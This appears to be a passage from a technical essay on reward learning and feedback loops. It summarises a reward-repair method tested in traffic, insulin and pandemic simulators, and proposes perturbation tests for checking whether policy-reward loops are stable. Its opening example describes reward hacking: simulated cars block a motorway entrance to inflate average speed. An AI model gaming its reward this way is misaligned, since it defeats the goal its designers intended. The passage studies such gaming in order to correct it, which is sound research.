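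Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked whether their own method has this weakness, using simulators instead of language models. A person first writes a flawed reward. In the traffic simulator, for example, the reward is the average speed, and the automated cars learn to block a motorway entrance so that nobody can merge. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and a simulated annotator with access to the true reward gives preferences between that policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. The method then uses all the preferences so far to fit a correction to the reward.

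New policies with different seeds reached near-optimal performance on the repaired rewards in simulators of traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic policy. Training them for longer than the original policies gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic simulators. In the insulin simulator, performance eventually deteriorated, so the repaired reward worked for a new policy only up to a certain amount of optimisation. The paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair.

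In the main runs, several competing methods also oscillated or got worse as they collected more preferences, because small changes in the reward produced very different policies. Zhao and colleagues describe this sensitivity in theory. The repair method was steadier in three of the four simulators. It became less stable when half of its preferences compared the current policy with itself instead of with the fixed reference policy, although this version eventually did better in the pandemic simulator.

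Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that if the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, the annotator has compared the two policies' behaviour, and the reward matches every comparison. The policy is optimal for that reward, so its behaviour never ranks below the reference policy's, either under the reward or by the annotator's standard.

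The proof assumes noiseless preferences over every relevant pair. It doesn't show that the policy eventually stops changing, or that it stops at the best option. In one of the paper's examples, the policy settles on an option better than the reference policy's choice but never reaches an even better one.

### Disturbing the loop

A few flat rounds don't rule out slow drift, especially when developers pool their data. In the earlier pooled example with a response of $a = 1.25$, a small displacement of the reward never stops growing, but it grows by only about 8% between the third and fourth rounds.

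Disturbing the loop would test its stability more directly. Once the curves are flat, developers would copy the complete state, including the policy, the reward model, the stored comparisons and any reference policy that the loop updates. One copy would continue unchanged as a control. In another, they could fine-tune the policy until a rare type of answer becomes ten percentage points more common. In a third, they could alter the reward by adding a small bonus for that type of answer. If the loop refits its reward model from scratch on pooled data, they should also alter some of the stored comparisons, because the next refit would discard any change to the old reward model's weights.

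Normal training would then resume in every copy. After each round, the developers would measure how far each disturbed copy is from the control. For the policy, they could compare outputs on a fixed set of prompts. For the reward, they should compare the gaps between fixed pairs of answers, not the raw scores. Several controls with different random seeds would show how far copies drift apart by chance. The reward and policy have returned if both distances fall to that level and stay there.

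Disturbing only the policy could make an unstable loop look stable. In the earlier example of two outputs and drifting taste, with $\tau = 5$, a curated share of one half and an adaptation rate of 0.01, the balanced state is unstable. If someone gives the first output a lead of ten percentage points in the policy but leaves taste alone, the lead falls below one point within four rounds, so the loop appears to recover. But taste has shifted slightly, and from about the tenth round the lead grows again, by about 1.5% a round. It takes roughly 260 rounds to get back to ten points. If someone slightly shifts the users' taste instead, the lead in the policy widens within a few rounds and doesn't die out.

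The test also has to run long enough to distinguish a disturbance that slowly shrinks from one that slowly grows. Suppose a disturbance of ten percentage points shrinks by 2% a round in one loop and grows by 1.5% a round in another. After four rounds, the differences from the control are 9.2 and 10.6 points. With 1,000 outputs from each copy, the standard error of each difference is about 2.2 points, which is too large to distinguish the two loops. After 50 rounds, the differences are 3.6 and 21 points.

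If a loop recovers from small disturbances, that is evidence only of local stability. To look for other end states, developers would have to repeat the whole run from different starting policies and rewards. The CIFAR-10 runs of Wei and colleagues began with different tastes but gave them little time to adapt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the starting reward in a small grid world where the task is to water tomatoes. Their method eventually reached near-optimal performance from a reward that wrongly penalised some tomatoes, though it needed more preferences than usual. It didn't reach that level from a randomly initialised reward network. That loop may have a second, worse end state, or it may have needed more rounds.
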